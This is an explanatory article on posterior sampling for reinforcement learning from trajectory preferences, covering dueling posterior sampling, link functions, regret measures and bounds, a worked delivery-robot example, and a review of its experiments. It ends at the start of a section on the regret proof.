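# Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning from trajectory preferences, and its regret guarantees

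## What is learned from trajectory comparisons, and how regret is measured

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner finds good behaviour by trial and error. The environment usually returns a number, the reward, after every action, and the learner tries to maximise the total. For many tasks, nobody can specify a suitable reward. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues note in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that users of robots and self-driving cars often have trouble doing so. A badly specified reward can encourage behaviour nobody wanted. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the learner instead attempts the task twice, and a person says which attempt was better. This one-bit answer is the only information the learner gets about what the person wants.

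The learner therefore has to learn both how the environment responds to its actions and what the person values, and it has to act while it is learning. Posterior sampling handles both in the same way. The learner starts with a probability distribution over possible environments and rewards (the prior) and updates it on the data by Bayes' rule to get the posterior. It then draws one candidate at random from the posterior and acts as if that candidate were the truth. The method is also called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who introduced it in 1933 for medical trials. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) recounts that the aim there was to treat patients well while still learning which treatment was best.

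### A robot with two routes

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions, a horizon H (the number of steps in one attempt), transition probabilities, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A policy picks an action for every state and step. Following a policy for H steps produces a trajectory, the sequence of states visited and actions taken.

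Suppose a delivery robot acts for H = 2 steps. At the first step, it chooses a short route or a long one. The long route always leads to a clear path, while the short route leads there with probability p and into mud otherwise. At the second step, the robot finishes the delivery, and its action makes no difference. The person's hidden rewards are 0.6 for choosing the short route, 0.2 for choosing the long one, 1 for finishing on the clear path and 0 for finishing in mud.

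The utility of a trajectory is its total hidden reward. Short-then-clear has utility 1.6, long-then-clear 1.2 and short-then-mud 0.6. The short route has an expected utility of 0.6 + p and the long route 1.2, so the short route is the better policy when p is above 0.6. The robot is not given p or any of the rewards.

In each episode the robot runs two policies, shows the person the resulting trajectories and gets one answer. It learns about the dynamics directly, because it can see whether it ended up in mud, but it learns about the rewards only through the answer. It therefore has to work out which state-action pairs account for a preference between whole trajectories, which is the problem of credit assignment. If the person prefers short-then-clear to long-then-clear, the reward for the clear path cancels because both trajectories include it, so the robot learns only about her preference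 between routes. If she prefers long-then-clear to short-then-mud, the robot cannot tell from that answer how much she cares about the route and how much about the mud.

Novoseller and colleagues describe a trajectory by a vector with SA entries, which count the visits to each state-action pair, so its utility is the product of this vector with the vector of rewards. The answer to a comparison then depends on the difference between the two trajectories' count vectors. All trajectories have H steps, so adding the same constant to every reward raises their utilities equally. Comparisons therefore cannot reveal the overall level of reward, but this level isn't needed to find the best policy, because adding a constant does not change which policy is best.

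### From utility to an answer

People are not perfectly consistent, so the model treats their answers as random. The link function Φ maps the difference in utility between two trajectories to the probability that the person prefers the first. Φ never decreases, and Φ(x) + Φ(−x) = 1, so if two trajectories have equal utility, the person prefers each with probability 1/2.

Three link functions are common in this literature. Under the noiseless link, the person always picks the trajectory with higher utility. Under the linear link, the probability of picking a trajectory rises linearly with the difference in utility. Under the logistic link, which defines the Bradley-Terry model, Φ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). For the robot, a linear link spanning all differences from −2 to 2 gives the following probabilities.

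| Preferred trajectory | Other trajectory | Utility difference | Noiseless | Linear | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, clear | Long, clear | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Long, clear | Short, mud | 0.6 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Short, clear | Short, mud | 1.0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

In this example, the noiseless person is the worst teacher of the three. Her answers reveal only the order of the three trajectories, which does not determine which route is better. The short route is better when p exceeds (1.2 − 0.6) / (1.6 − 0.6) = 0.6, but other utilities in the same order could put that threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. A person who sometimes errs also reveals the sizes of the gaps between the utilities through how often she errs.

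This is why regret bounds depend on the slope of the link function. Where the curve is flat, a change in utility hardly changes the answers, and the learner gets little information from them. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, measure the effect with a constant called kappa (κ). They require the slope of Φ to be at least 1/κ at every utility difference between −H and H, so the smallest κ that works is the reciprocal of the smallest slope. For the Bradley-Terry model the slope is

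Φ′(x) = Φ(x) · (1 − Φ(x)) = 1 / (2 + e^x + e^(−x)).

The sum e^x + e^(−x) equals 2 at x = 0 and grows as x moves away from zero in either direction. The slope is therefore largest at zero, where it is 1/4, and smallest at the two ends of the range, x = H and x = −H. Taking the reciprocal there gives

κ = 2 + e^H + e^(−H).

For the robot, κ is about 9.5. At H = 10 it is about 22,000, and at H = 20 about 485 million. Two utility differences a distance δ apart may produce preference probabilities only δ/κ apart, so an error in an estimated probability can correspond to an error κ times as large in the utility difference. κ is pessimistic because it reflects the most lopsided comparison the range allows, even if the learner seldom or never makes one. For example, no two of the robot's trajectories differ by more than 1.0 in utility, where the reciprocal slope is only 5.1. The noiseless link has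 slope zero everywhere except at the jump, so it has no finite κ.

The linear link gives a much smaller κ. Stretched over [−H, H], it has slope 1/(2H), so κ = 2H. If utilities are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the linear link has κ = 2, the value Wu and Sun give, and κ for Bradley-Terry falls to about 5.1. But scaling utilities while keeping the same logistic curve is a strong assumption about the person. With differences capped at 1, the curve never rises above 0.73, so the person would choose the worst possible trajectory over the best more than a quarter of the time.

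### Posterior sampling, step by step

The preference methods all extend an algorithm for numerical rewards, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). Malcolm Strens proposed it in 2000 as a heuristic, under the name Bayesian dynamic programming. It runs like this:

1. Choose a prior over MDPs, covering both the dynamics and the rewards.
2. At the start of an episode, update the prior on everything observed so far and draw one complete MDP from the resulting posterior.
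3. Compute the policy that is optimal for the drawn MDP, working backwards from the last step.
4. Follow that policy for all H steps, recording the states, actions and rewards.
5. Return to step 2.

Posterior sampling explores without an explicit rule for doing so. While the posterior is wide, successive draws differ, and so do their optimal policies. As the posterior narrows, the draws become more similar.

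Suppose the robot already knows the rewards and its prior gives equal weight to p = 0.9 and p = 0.3. In the first episode it draws each value with probability 1/2, taking the short route if it draws 0.9 and the long route if it draws 0.3. If it takes the short route and lands in mud, the probability of p = 0.9 drops from 1/2 to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7) = 1/8, so the robot will try the short route in the next episode with probability 1/8. If it takes the long route, it learns nothing about p.

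The main alternative to PSRL is optimism, in which an algorithm builds a set of all MDPs still plausible given the data and follows the policy that would do best in the most favourable of them. This requires searching the whole set, whereas PSRL solves only one MDP. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that optimism also wastes data. Optimistic algorithms that run in reasonable time usually bound each state-action pair separately, and the resulting box of plausible MDPs has corners where every estimate is too favourable at once.

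Simulations support this in at least some environments. RiverSwim is a chain of six states with a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right, and attempts to swim right often fail. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, compared PSRL with UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm, over 10,000 steps in this environment. The total reward lost relative to the optimal policy was about 69 for PSRL and about 1,260 for UCRL2.

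Posterior sampling needs two changes to learn from comparisons. Dueling posterior sampling, for instance, draws two MDPs per episode instead of one, and updates its posterior over rewards using the person's preference between the resulting trajectories.

### Why a random draw can stand in for the truth

Analysing any learner's losses runs into an awkward quantity, the value of the best policy in the true environment, which the learner never sees. PSRL has a way round it. Write M for the true MDP and M′ for the drawn one. Let V(π, M) be the expected utility of policy π in M, and Vmax(M) the largest value any policy achieves there. PSRL follows π′, the optimal policy for M′, so in one episode it loses

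Vmax(M) − V(π′, M).

Now fix the history, meaning everything the learner has observed so far. Given that history, the posterior is the distribution of M, assuming that the prior was right. It is also the distribution of M′, because the learner draws M′ from it. Before the draw, then, M and M′ are statistically indistinguishable, and any quantity computed from one has the same expectation as the same quantity computed from the other. In particular, Vmax(M) and Vmax(M′) have equal expectations. One can therefore swap the first for the second, and since π′ is optimal for M′, Vmax(M′) is just V(π′, M′). The expected loss becomes the expectation of

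V(π′, M′) − V(π′, M).

The expression no longer contains the unknown optimal policy, only the difference between the value the learner expected from the policy it followed and that policy's actual value. The robot's first episode has four equally likely cases.

| True p | Drawn p | Route taken | Actual loss | Expected minus delivered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Short | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | Long | 0.3 | 0 |
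| 0.3 | 0.9 | Short | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Long | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The identity only requires the last two columns to agree on average, and they do, although they differ row by row. When the true p is 0.9 and the robot draws 0.3, it loses 0.3 but observes no surprise that could alert it to the loss. Cases in which the robot is too optimistic offset this gap in the average.

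The rest of the analysis breaks the gap into single steps. Osband and colleagues show that V(π′, M′) − V(π′, M) equals the expected sum of two errors over the steps of the trajectory the learner actually follows: the error in the drawn reward, and the error in the drawn transition probabilities weighted by the value of the next state. The 0.6 in the table is an error of the second kind, because the drawn probability of reaching the clear path is 0.6 too high and the reward there is 1. Both errors concern state-action pairs that the learner visits. Each visit provides more data about the pair, so the errors shrink, and a regret bound follows from counting visits.

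Replacing Vmax(M) with Vmax(M′) works with any kind of data, including comparisons without numerical rewards, as long as the learner computes the correct posterior.

### What regret counts

Regret is the value a learner loses against the optimal policy. When each episode compares two policies, π₁ and π₂, the regret over K episodes is the sum over episodes of

2·Vmax(M) − V(π₁, M) − V(π₂, M).

Counting the regret of both policies is standard in dueling bandits, the one-step version of this problem, and Novoseller et al. and Wu and Sun both follow this convention. Both policies count because both run in the real environment. A patient who gets the worse treatment is worse off whether the doctor thought it best or included it for comparison. If only one policy's regret counted, the learner could always use its best guess for that policy and experiment with the other without adding to its measured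 regret.

Under this convention, regret accrues on each trajectory separately, but the learner gets information about the reward only from the difference between the two. This creates a difficulty that does not arise with numerical rewards. Running the optimal policy twice has zero regret but may teach the learner nothing. If the robot runs the long route twice, for example, the person sees two identical trajectories and is equally likely to pick either one.

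Regret guarantees vary in strength. Bayesian regret is the expected regret when the true environment is drawn from the learner's prior. A bound on it is useful to a designer who will deploy the learner in many environments and whose prior matches their actual distribution. It is less useful to someone who cares about one particular environment. Regret is never negative, so if the prior gives that environment probability q, the expected regret there is at most the Bayesian regret divided by q. For the robot, q is 1/2, so the bound is twice the Bayesian regret. If q is one in a million, the bound is a million times the Bayesian regret, and if the prior ruled the environment out, there is no bound. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) also caution in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* that an algorithm can do well on average over the prior and still learn badly in individual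 environments.

A worst-case regret bound holds for every environment in a stated class, so it covers a user who has only one environment and no view about priors. As Osband and Van Roy observe, it implies the same bound on Bayesian regret for every prior over that class, but a Bayesian regret bound does not generally imply a worst-case one. To get worst-case bounds, researchers have often had to modify posterior sampling, for instance by adding some optimism.

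Simple regret counts only the value lost by the single policy returned at the end, not the losses during learning. It suits training in a simulator, or in a trial that is going ahead anyway, when the resulting policy will then be deployed. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) works in this setting. A bound on cumulative regret also gives a bound on simple regret. If the learner returns one of its 2K policies uniformly at random, the expected simple regret is the expected cumulative regret divided by 2K, so if cumulative regret grows like √K, simple regret shrinks like 1/√K. A bound on simple regret gives no comparable bound on cumulative regret, because a learner can perform badly in all K episodes and still return an excellent policy.

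### Where posterior sampling stands with numerical rewards

Osband and colleagues proved the first regret bound for PSRL in 2013, one of the first for any reinforcement learning algorithm not based on optimism. They showed that, for any prior, the Bayesian regret over K episodes is at most of order S√(AH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors and with one policy run per episode. Such bounds are usually compared with the minimax rate, the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm could achieve. When the dynamics are the same at every step of an episode, that rate is H√(SAK), so the 2013 bound was too large by a factor of √(SH). Osband and Van Roy later removed the factor of √S for a special kind of prior and conjectured that PSRL reaches the minimax rate.

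In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that posterior sampling attains the minimax regret rate. Their main theorem covers the harder case in which dynamics and rewards may change from step to step, where the minimax rate is √(SAH³K). The theorem holds for any prior, including one under which rewards and transitions depend on each other.

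| Result | Dynamics | Prior | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues | Same at every step | Any | S√(AH³K) |
| Osband and Van Roy | Same at every step | Independent Dirichlet transitions | √(SAH³K) |
| Goo and Hong | Same at every step | Any | H√(SAK), minimax |
| Goo and Hong | May change by step | Any | √(SAH³K), minimax |

The transition error is hard to bound because it multiplies the error in the drawn dynamics by the drawn model's own estimate of how good each next state is, and both come from the same draw. If the values of the next states were fixed in advance, ordinary averaging would give a good bound. A bound that covers every possible set of values at once is larger by a factor of √S. Goo and Hong instead compare the drawn dynamics with the observed transition frequencies using the drawn model's values, and those frequencies with the true dynamics using the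 true values. Each comparison uses a model's own values, which are fixed once the model is, so averaging works. A leftover term, weighted by the difference between the two sets of values, still carries the factor of √S. But that difference is small whenever the regret and the one-step errors are small, so the extra factor is limited to a term of order S²AH² that grows only logarithmically with K.

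The theorem holds for any prior, but it bounds Bayesian regret, so the environment must be drawn from the prior the learner uses. It also assumes exact posterior draws, exact planning, and observed rewards. Each visit to a state-action pair returns a numerical reward, so after N visits the average is off by roughly 1/√N, and the reward error becomes a minor part of the total. A learner that sees only comparisons never observes a reward for a single state-action pair, so it cannot use this step of the proof.

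The learner receives a person's preference between two whole trajectories, which it can interpret only with a model of the person. This requires two separate assumptions. Realizability means that the true reward and dynamics lie in the class of models the learner uses, for example that utility is a sum of rewards over state-action pairs. Correct specification means that the assumed link function matches how the person answers and that the prior is right. Either assumption can fail while the other holds. Someone may follow the Bradley-Terry curve exactly while judging trajectories by something no sum of rewards can express, or may have an additive utility but answer by some other rule.

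## Dueling posterior sampling: the algorithm and its experiments

Dueling posterior sampling (DPS) combines PSRL with an algorithm for the dueling bandit, a simpler problem with no states or dynamics. In each round of a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options, called arms, from a fixed set and finds out which one wins. Novoseller and colleagues borrowed from this setting the idea of drawing twice from a single posterior, and added a way to trace each preference back to the states and actions in the two trajectories. They also proved an asymptotic bound on the algorithm's Bayesian regret, to their knowledge the first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning.

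### Self-Sparring

Ordinary bandit algorithms need a numerical reward for each arm they play, and a duel doesn't supply one. In 2014, Ailon, Karnin and Joachims proposed a workaround called Sparring, in which two ordinary bandit algorithms play against each other. Each picks an arm, and the algorithm whose arm wins receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0.

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-dueling Bandits with Dependent Arms*, replaced the two algorithms with a single one that plays both sides. The simplest version of their algorithm, Self-Sparring, runs like this:

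1. Keep a count of wins and losses for each arm, starting from zero.
2. For each arm, draw a score from a Beta distribution with parameters wins + 1 and losses + 1. This distribution lies between 0 and 1, centres near the arm's share of wins, and narrows as the arm plays more duels.
3. Pick the arm with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh scores to pick the opponent.
5. Hold the duel and update the counts of both arms.

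Early on, the scores vary a lot, so the two picks usually differ and the duel is informative. Once one arm is clearly ahead, both picks tend to be that arm. The learner then duels the best arm against itself, which adds no regret.

An arm's share of wins depends on which opponents it happened to face, so the counts could in principle mislead. Sui and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call approximate linearity. Write φ(a, b) for the probability that a beats b, minus 1/2. For any three arms where a is better than b and b is better than c, the condition requires

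φ(a, c) − φ(b, c) ≥ γ · φ(a, b)

for some constant γ > 0. In other words, the better of two arms must also do measurably better against a common, weaker opponent. The noiseless link fails this test. Arms a and b both beat c every time, so the left side is zero while the right side is γ/2. Under approximate linearity, Sui and colleagues show that regret grows in proportion to the number of arms and to the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their proof first shows that the picks converge to the best arm. It then treats one side of the duel as an ordinary bandit facing fixed opponents, and finally lets the opponents drift towards their limit. The regret proof for DPS follows the same outline.

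Self-Sparring could be applied to reinforcement learning by treating every policy as an arm, but an environment with S states, A actions and H steps has up to A^(SH) deterministic policies. RiverSwim, with 6 states, 2 actions and 50 steps, has 2^300, or about 10^90. That is too many to learn about separately, so DPS learns the rewards and dynamics, from which it can calculate the value of any policy.

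### One episode, step by step

DPS keeps one posterior over the dynamics and another over the rewards. Each episode goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of transition probabilities from the dynamics posterior and a vector of rewards from the reward posterior. Together they form a complete MDP.
2. Find the optimal policy for this MDP by value iteration, the same backward calculation that PSRL uses.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 with fresh draws to get a second policy.
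4. Run each policy for H steps.
5. Ask the person which of the two trajectories is better.
6. Update the dynamics posterior on the transitions in both trajectories, and the reward posterior on the answer.

The dynamics are easy to learn because the learner sees every transition. For each state-action pair, DPS keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. It has one parameter for each possible next state, and each observed transition adds 1 to the matching parameter. The expected probability of a next state is its parameter divided by the sum of all of them. Suppose the delivery robot's parameters for the short route start at 1 for the clear path and 1 for mud. If the robot takes that route and reaches the clear path three times and mud once, the parameters become 4 and 2. The expected value of p is then 2/3, and the robot's draws of p will vary around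 that value.

The two policies come from separate draws from the same posteriors. If DPS used one draw for both, then in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state the two trajectories would always be identical, and the answers would give no information about the rewards. With separate draws, the policies differ as long as the posteriors leave real doubt about which policy is best.

### From answers to rewards

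The reward posterior is the hard part, because the learner must use each preference to update its estimates of up to SA separate rewards. DPS handles this with Bayesian linear regression.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the count vectors of the two trajectories, and let x = x₂ − x₁. The label y is 1/2 if the person prefers the second trajectory and −1/2 if she prefers the first. Under the linear link, she prefers the second with probability 1/2 + r·x, where r is the vector of rewards multiplied by the slope of the link. (The rescaling does not affect which policy is best.) The expected label is therefore

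½ · (½ + r·x) − ½ · (½ − r·x) = r·x.

This is an ordinary regression problem, with x as the input, y as the output and the rewards as the unknown coefficients. The estimate is the one from ridge regression, which minimises the squared errors plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of r:

M = λI + Σ x xᵀ

r̂ = M⁻¹ Σ y x

Both sums run over all past episodes, and I is the identity matrix. M measures how much evidence the comparisons so far provide about each combination of rewards. DPS then draws its rewards from a Gaussian distribution with mean r̂ and covariance β²M⁻¹, so the draws vary most in the combinations with the least evidence.

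The factor β widens the distribution. Its formula comes from the theory of linear bandits:

β = R · √(2 log(√det(M) / (λ^(d/2) δ))) + √λ · B.

Here d = SA, R is a bound on the noise in the labels (1 is always large enough), B is a known limit on the length of r, and δ is a failure probability that the designer chooses. This β guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true rewards lie inside an ellipsoid of radius β around the estimate in every episode. β grows as data accumulate, but only about as fast as the square root of a logarithm.

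This Gaussian is not strictly a posterior, for two reasons given in Novoseller (2021), *Online Learning from Human Feedback with Applications to Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. Multiplying the covariance by β² produces a distribution that no longer equals a prior times a likelihood. Even without β, the model assumes Gaussian noise in labels that can take only two values. The exact posterior multiplies the prior by 1/2 + r·x each time the person prefers the second trajectory and by 1/2 − r·x each time she prefers the first. It has no closed form, so a learner can only draw from it approximately.

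The algorithm in the experiments also differs from the one in the theorem. Novoseller and colleagues found that β made the learner explore too much, so they left it out of their simulations. They used a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise with a fixed variance σ², which they tuned.

### One update by hand

Take an environment with one state and two actions, and let H = 2. In the first episode, the first policy takes action 1 twice and the second takes action 2 twice, so the count vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The person prefers the second trajectory. With λ = 1,

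x = (0, 2) − (2, 0) = (−2, 2), and y = 1/2.

Multiplying x by its transpose gives [[4, −4], [−4, 4]], and adding the identity matrix gives

M = [[5, −4], [−4, 5]], with inverse M⁻¹ = (1/9) · [[5, 4], [4, 5]].

Since yx = (−1, 1), the estimate is

r̂ = (1/9) · (−5 + 4, −4 + 5) = (−1/9, 1/9).

The learner now estimates that action 2's reward is 2/9 higher than action 1's. Without β, each reward has variance 5/9 and the two have covariance 4/9, so the gap between them has variance 5/9 + 5/9 − 8/9 = 2/9. A draw therefore favours action 2 with a probability of only 68%. The next table continues the example, assuming that action 2 also wins every later comparison between the two.

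| Answers for action 2 | Estimated gap | Variance of the gap | Variance of the sum | A draw favours action 2 | The next two draws disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 2 | 68% | 43% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 2 | 87% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 2 | 94% | 11% |

When both draws favour the same action, the two trajectories are identical, x is zero, and the answer changes nothing. The last column therefore gives the chance that the next episode yields any information about the rewards. This chance falls as the learner improves, so DPS collects evidence more slowly as its regret shrinks.

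The example also shows the effect of β. With R = 1, δ = 0.1 and both rewards between 0 and 1/4, β is about 3 after the first answer, which lowers the chance that a draw favours action 2 from 68% to 56%. Exact Bayesian updating gives a probability of 2/3 that action 2 is better, if each reward was initially equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/4, the widest such range for which the linear link gives valid probabilities. The 68% obtained without β is much closer to this, but partly by luck, since that version estimates the gap as 2/9, more than five times the exact answer of 1/24.

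With only one state, there is little credit to assign. The delivery robot's task is harder because it must separate the value of a route from the value of an ending. Suppose the person first prefers long-then-clear to short-then-mud, and in a later episode prefers short-then-clear to long-then-clear. If we again set λ = 1 and count each ending as a single state-action pair, we get the following estimates.

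| | Short route | Long route | Clear path | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first answer | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| After both answers | 0.09 | −0.09 | 0.23 | −0.23 |

After the first answer, the regression splits the blame evenly between the short route and the mud, although the person actually prefers the short route. The second answer corrects this and also more than doubles the blame on the mud, even though neither trajectory in that comparison went through any. If the short route is good, the mud must be the reason short-then-mud lost. This inference needs no separate rule because it follows from M, whose off-diagonal entries record which rewards the earlier comparison could not tell apart.

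### The reward level stays unknown

In the one-state example, the variance of the sum of the two rewards starts at 2 and stays there however many answers arrive. This happens in every fixed-length problem. The entries of a count vector add up to H, so the entries of a difference between two count vectors add up to zero, as −2 and 2 do. If **1** is the vector of ones, then x·**1** = 0 for every comparison, and therefore

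M**1** = λ**1**.

The data add nothing to M in this direction, so the entries of r̂ always sum to zero, and the variance of the sum of all the rewards, before any widening by β, stays at its starting value of SA/λ. The learner can become certain about every difference between rewards that affects its choices without learning anything about their overall level.

The overall level of the rewards in each draw from the reward distribution is therefore arbitrary. In the example, one draw might be (0.1, 0.3) and another (5.1, 5.3), and value iteration picks action 2 in both cases. The policy's calculated value differs by 10 between these draws, but DPS uses that value only to compare policies within the same draw.

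Comparisons also cannot detect a second kind of change to the robot's rewards. Each trajectory contains exactly one route and one ending, so adding 1 to both route rewards and subtracting 1 from both ending rewards changes no utility. In the table above, the two route estimates sum to zero, and so do the two ending estimates. More generally, a change to the rewards that shifts every trajectory's utility by the same amount affects neither the comparisons nor the choice of policy.

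The argument requires a fixed H. If an episode can end early, adding a positive constant to every reward favours longer trajectories, so the level of the rewards matters. A reward of −1 per step makes it best to finish quickly, while +1 makes it best to continue as long as possible. However, when two trajectories differ in length, their count differences do not sum to zero, so comparing them gives the learner evidence about the level.

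### Two Gaussian-process alternatives

The ridge prior treats every state-action pair as unrelated to the others, which wastes information when states have a natural geometry, as positions on a track do. A Gaussian process prior lets the rewards of nearby pairs vary together, so evidence about one pair shifts the estimates for its neighbours. Novoseller and colleagues tried two Gaussian process models but have no full regret proof for either.

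Gaussian process regression labels each trajectory 1/2 if it wins and −1/2 if it loses, and treats the label as a noisy measurement of the trajectory's utility. It uses each trajectory's own counts rather than the difference between the two trajectories' counts. This approximation is crude because an excellent trajectory that narrowly loses to a better one gets the same label as a terrible one. The model's uncertainty about the overall reward level also shrinks, even though the comparisons provide no evidence about that level. This does no harm when H is fixed.

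The Gaussian process preference model is more principled. It passes the difference in utility through a link function, the logistic curve in the experiments, to get the probability of each answer. The resulting posterior has no simple form, so the learner uses the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable reward vector and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature at that point. A tunable factor scales the covariance to control how much the learner explores. If the prior treats all pairs as unrelated, the model reduces to Bayesian logistic regression.

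### The experiments

Novoseller and colleagues tested DPS in three simulated environments, with 100 runs of each algorithm.

| Environment | States | Actions | Rewards to learn | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | 12 | 50 |
| Random MDPs | 10 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 3 | 300 | up to 500 |

RiverSwim is the same chain that Osband and colleagues used to test PSRL, and an agent there can settle for the small reward because it is quicker to find. The random MDPs have sparse dynamics and rewards, so most actions lead to only a few likely next states and a few state-action pairs give most of the reward. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Each step gives a reward of -1 until the car reaches the top, and the 100 states combine 10 positions with 10 velocities.

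The experiments used simulated raters, which chose between two trajectories at random with probabilities that depended on the trajectories' hidden total rewards. Four of the five raters in each environment used the logistic link, with the difference in total reward divided by a constant c, so a larger c made the answers noisier. For RiverSwim and the random MDPs, c was 0.001, 1, 2 or 10, and for Mountain Car, where totals vary more, it was 0.001, 10, 20 or 100. (The paper's text gives the lowest value as 0.001, but some of its tables give 0.0001. The rater is almost perfectly consistent at either value.) If one trajectory's total is higher by 1, a rater with c = 1 prefers it 73% of the time and a rater with c = 10 only 52% of the time. The fifth rater used a linear link and was noisier than the logistic ones.

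Novoseller and colleagues compared DPS with two other algorithms. Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), from Wirth and Fürnkranz, also learns from preferences between trajectories, but it explores by sometimes taking a random action. PSRL received the true reward at every step, and they treated its performance as an upper bound for any preference-based method.

DPS clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with PSRL. The second result is more impressive because, in the environments with 50-step episodes, PSRL gets 100 numerical rewards from two runs, while DPS gets a single bit. The choice of credit-assignment model made little difference, although the Gaussian-process models often did best. In RiverSwim and the random MDPs, that advantage cannot have come from sharing evidence between neighbouring states, because the researchers switched the sharing off.

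The win over EPMC is weaker evidence for DPS, because EPMC was a weak baseline. EPMC is not designed to collect reward while learning, and it assumes that both trajectories start in the same state, but Mountain Car's starting states are random. Tuning does not explain EPMC's loss, however. The researchers tuned EPMC separately for each environment and rater, trying 81 combinations of settings, whereas they tuned DPS once per environment, using only the least noisy rater.

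Noisier preferences usually made DPS worse. In RiverSwim, however, most versions of DPS did best with c = 1, the second-lowest noise level, even though the researchers had tuned them for the lowest. Their explanation is that nearly noiseless preferences make it harder to escape the local optimum of settling for the small reward.

The likely mechanism is that a nearly noiseless rater exaggerates small differences. Suppose two early trajectories both stay near the small reward and their total rewards differ by 0.05. With c = 0.001, the rater picks the better one practically every time, and the regression receives the same label as it would if that trajectory had reached the large reward. The learner soon becomes confident that it should stay near the small reward. With c = 1, the rater picks the better one only 51% of the time, so over many comparisons these labels roughly cancel out, while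 the large reward still produces a clear preference. The same effect made the noiseless person the worst teacher for the delivery robot.

DPS did well in the simulations even when the link function was misspecified. Bayesian linear regression assumes a linear link, but most of the simulated raters were logistic, and the least noisy one was close to a step function. The simulations do not test the assumption that utility is a sum of rewards over state-action pairs, because every rater judged trajectories by such a sum.

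The results also call for caution because the researchers tuned DPS by running each candidate setting 30 times and checking the true reward it earned. This would be impossible with a real person, whose reward is hidden. In Mountain Car, even the dynamics prior needed tuning, and the best starting value for the Dirichlet parameters was 0.0005. With 100 possible next states and a starting value of 1, a single observed transition raises the expected probability of that next state to only about 2%. With 0.0005, it raises it to about 95%, which suits a car that moves predictably. However, when the researchers later varied the settings of the reward models, they found DPS largely robust to the changes.

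Novoseller's thesis adds a more direct test of drawing both options from one posterior. It applies DPS to dueling bandits with 1,000 arms, each described by 3, 5 or 10 features, and compares it with Sparring, using two optimistic bandit algorithms as the players. Over 500 rounds in each of 100 random environments, DPS was competitive with both Sparring baselines, even though Novoseller tuned the baselines separately for every condition and used one set of parameters for each version of DPS. Novoseller suggests this may be because DPS uses the difference between the two arms, while each Sparring player uses only whether its own arm won and ignores which arm it faced.

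Later work on learning from offline comparisons uses DPS as a baseline. The closest this line of research comes to a test with people is a bandit study from the same thesis. Novoseller and collaborators extended Self-Sparring to choose walking gaits for people wearing a robotic exoskeleton. Users said which of two gaits felt better and sometimes suggested an improvement. In one experiment, three people each tried 20 gaits with different step lengths, and the algorithm settled on a similar but distinct optimum for each. A later version adjusted six gait features at once for six able-bodied users, over 30 trials each. These users supplied real preferences, but each gait was a single arm, so the algorithm had no dynamics to learn and did not need to work out which moment of a walk led to the preference.

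## The regret proof for dueling posterior sampling

Novoseller and colleagues tried to prove that the Bayesian regret of DPS grows no faster than √K. Their proof has gaps in how it treats unknown dynamics and in what it assumes about the draws. But if the dynamics are known and the draws come from the exact posterior, its central argument holds and bounds the regret for any number of episodes.

### The assumptions and the theorem

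The theorem rests on four stated assumptions:

1. Utility is a sum of rewards over state-action pairs.
2. Answers depend only on the difference in utility, through a link function, which the regret proof takes to be linear.
3. The noise in the labels is sub-Gaussian. It averages zero, and large deviations are no more likely than under a Gaussian of some fixed width R.
4. The designer knows an upper limit on the length of the reward vector.

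Under the linear link, the third assumption follows from the second, with R = 1. The fourth is included because its limit appears in the formula for β, the factor that widens the reward distribution.

The proof uses the regression's rescaled rewards, for which the link has slope 1. In these units, the theorem states that with probability 1 − δ, the Bayesian regret of DPS has an asymptotic rate of

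S √(2AKH log A),

where log is the natural logarithm.

Novoseller and colleagues write this as S√(2AT log A), but they use T in two ways. In their definition of regret for both policies, T counts both policies' steps, so T = 2KH. In the single-policy lemmas, T counts only that policy's steps, so T = KH. The theorem adds two single-policy bounds of S√(AT log A / 2) each, so its T must be KH. Reading it as 2KH would make the rate too large by a factor of √2.

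To compare this with PSRL, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the linear link spans all utility differences from −H to H. Its slope is then 1/(2H), so regret in the original units is 2H times as large, or about 2.8 · S√(AH³K log A). Apart from logarithms, this has the same dependence on S, A, H and K as the 2013 bound for PSRL. However, the comparison favors DPS because the PSRL bound includes the regret from learning the dynamics, while the DPS rate treats them as already learned.

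### Why the usual proof fails

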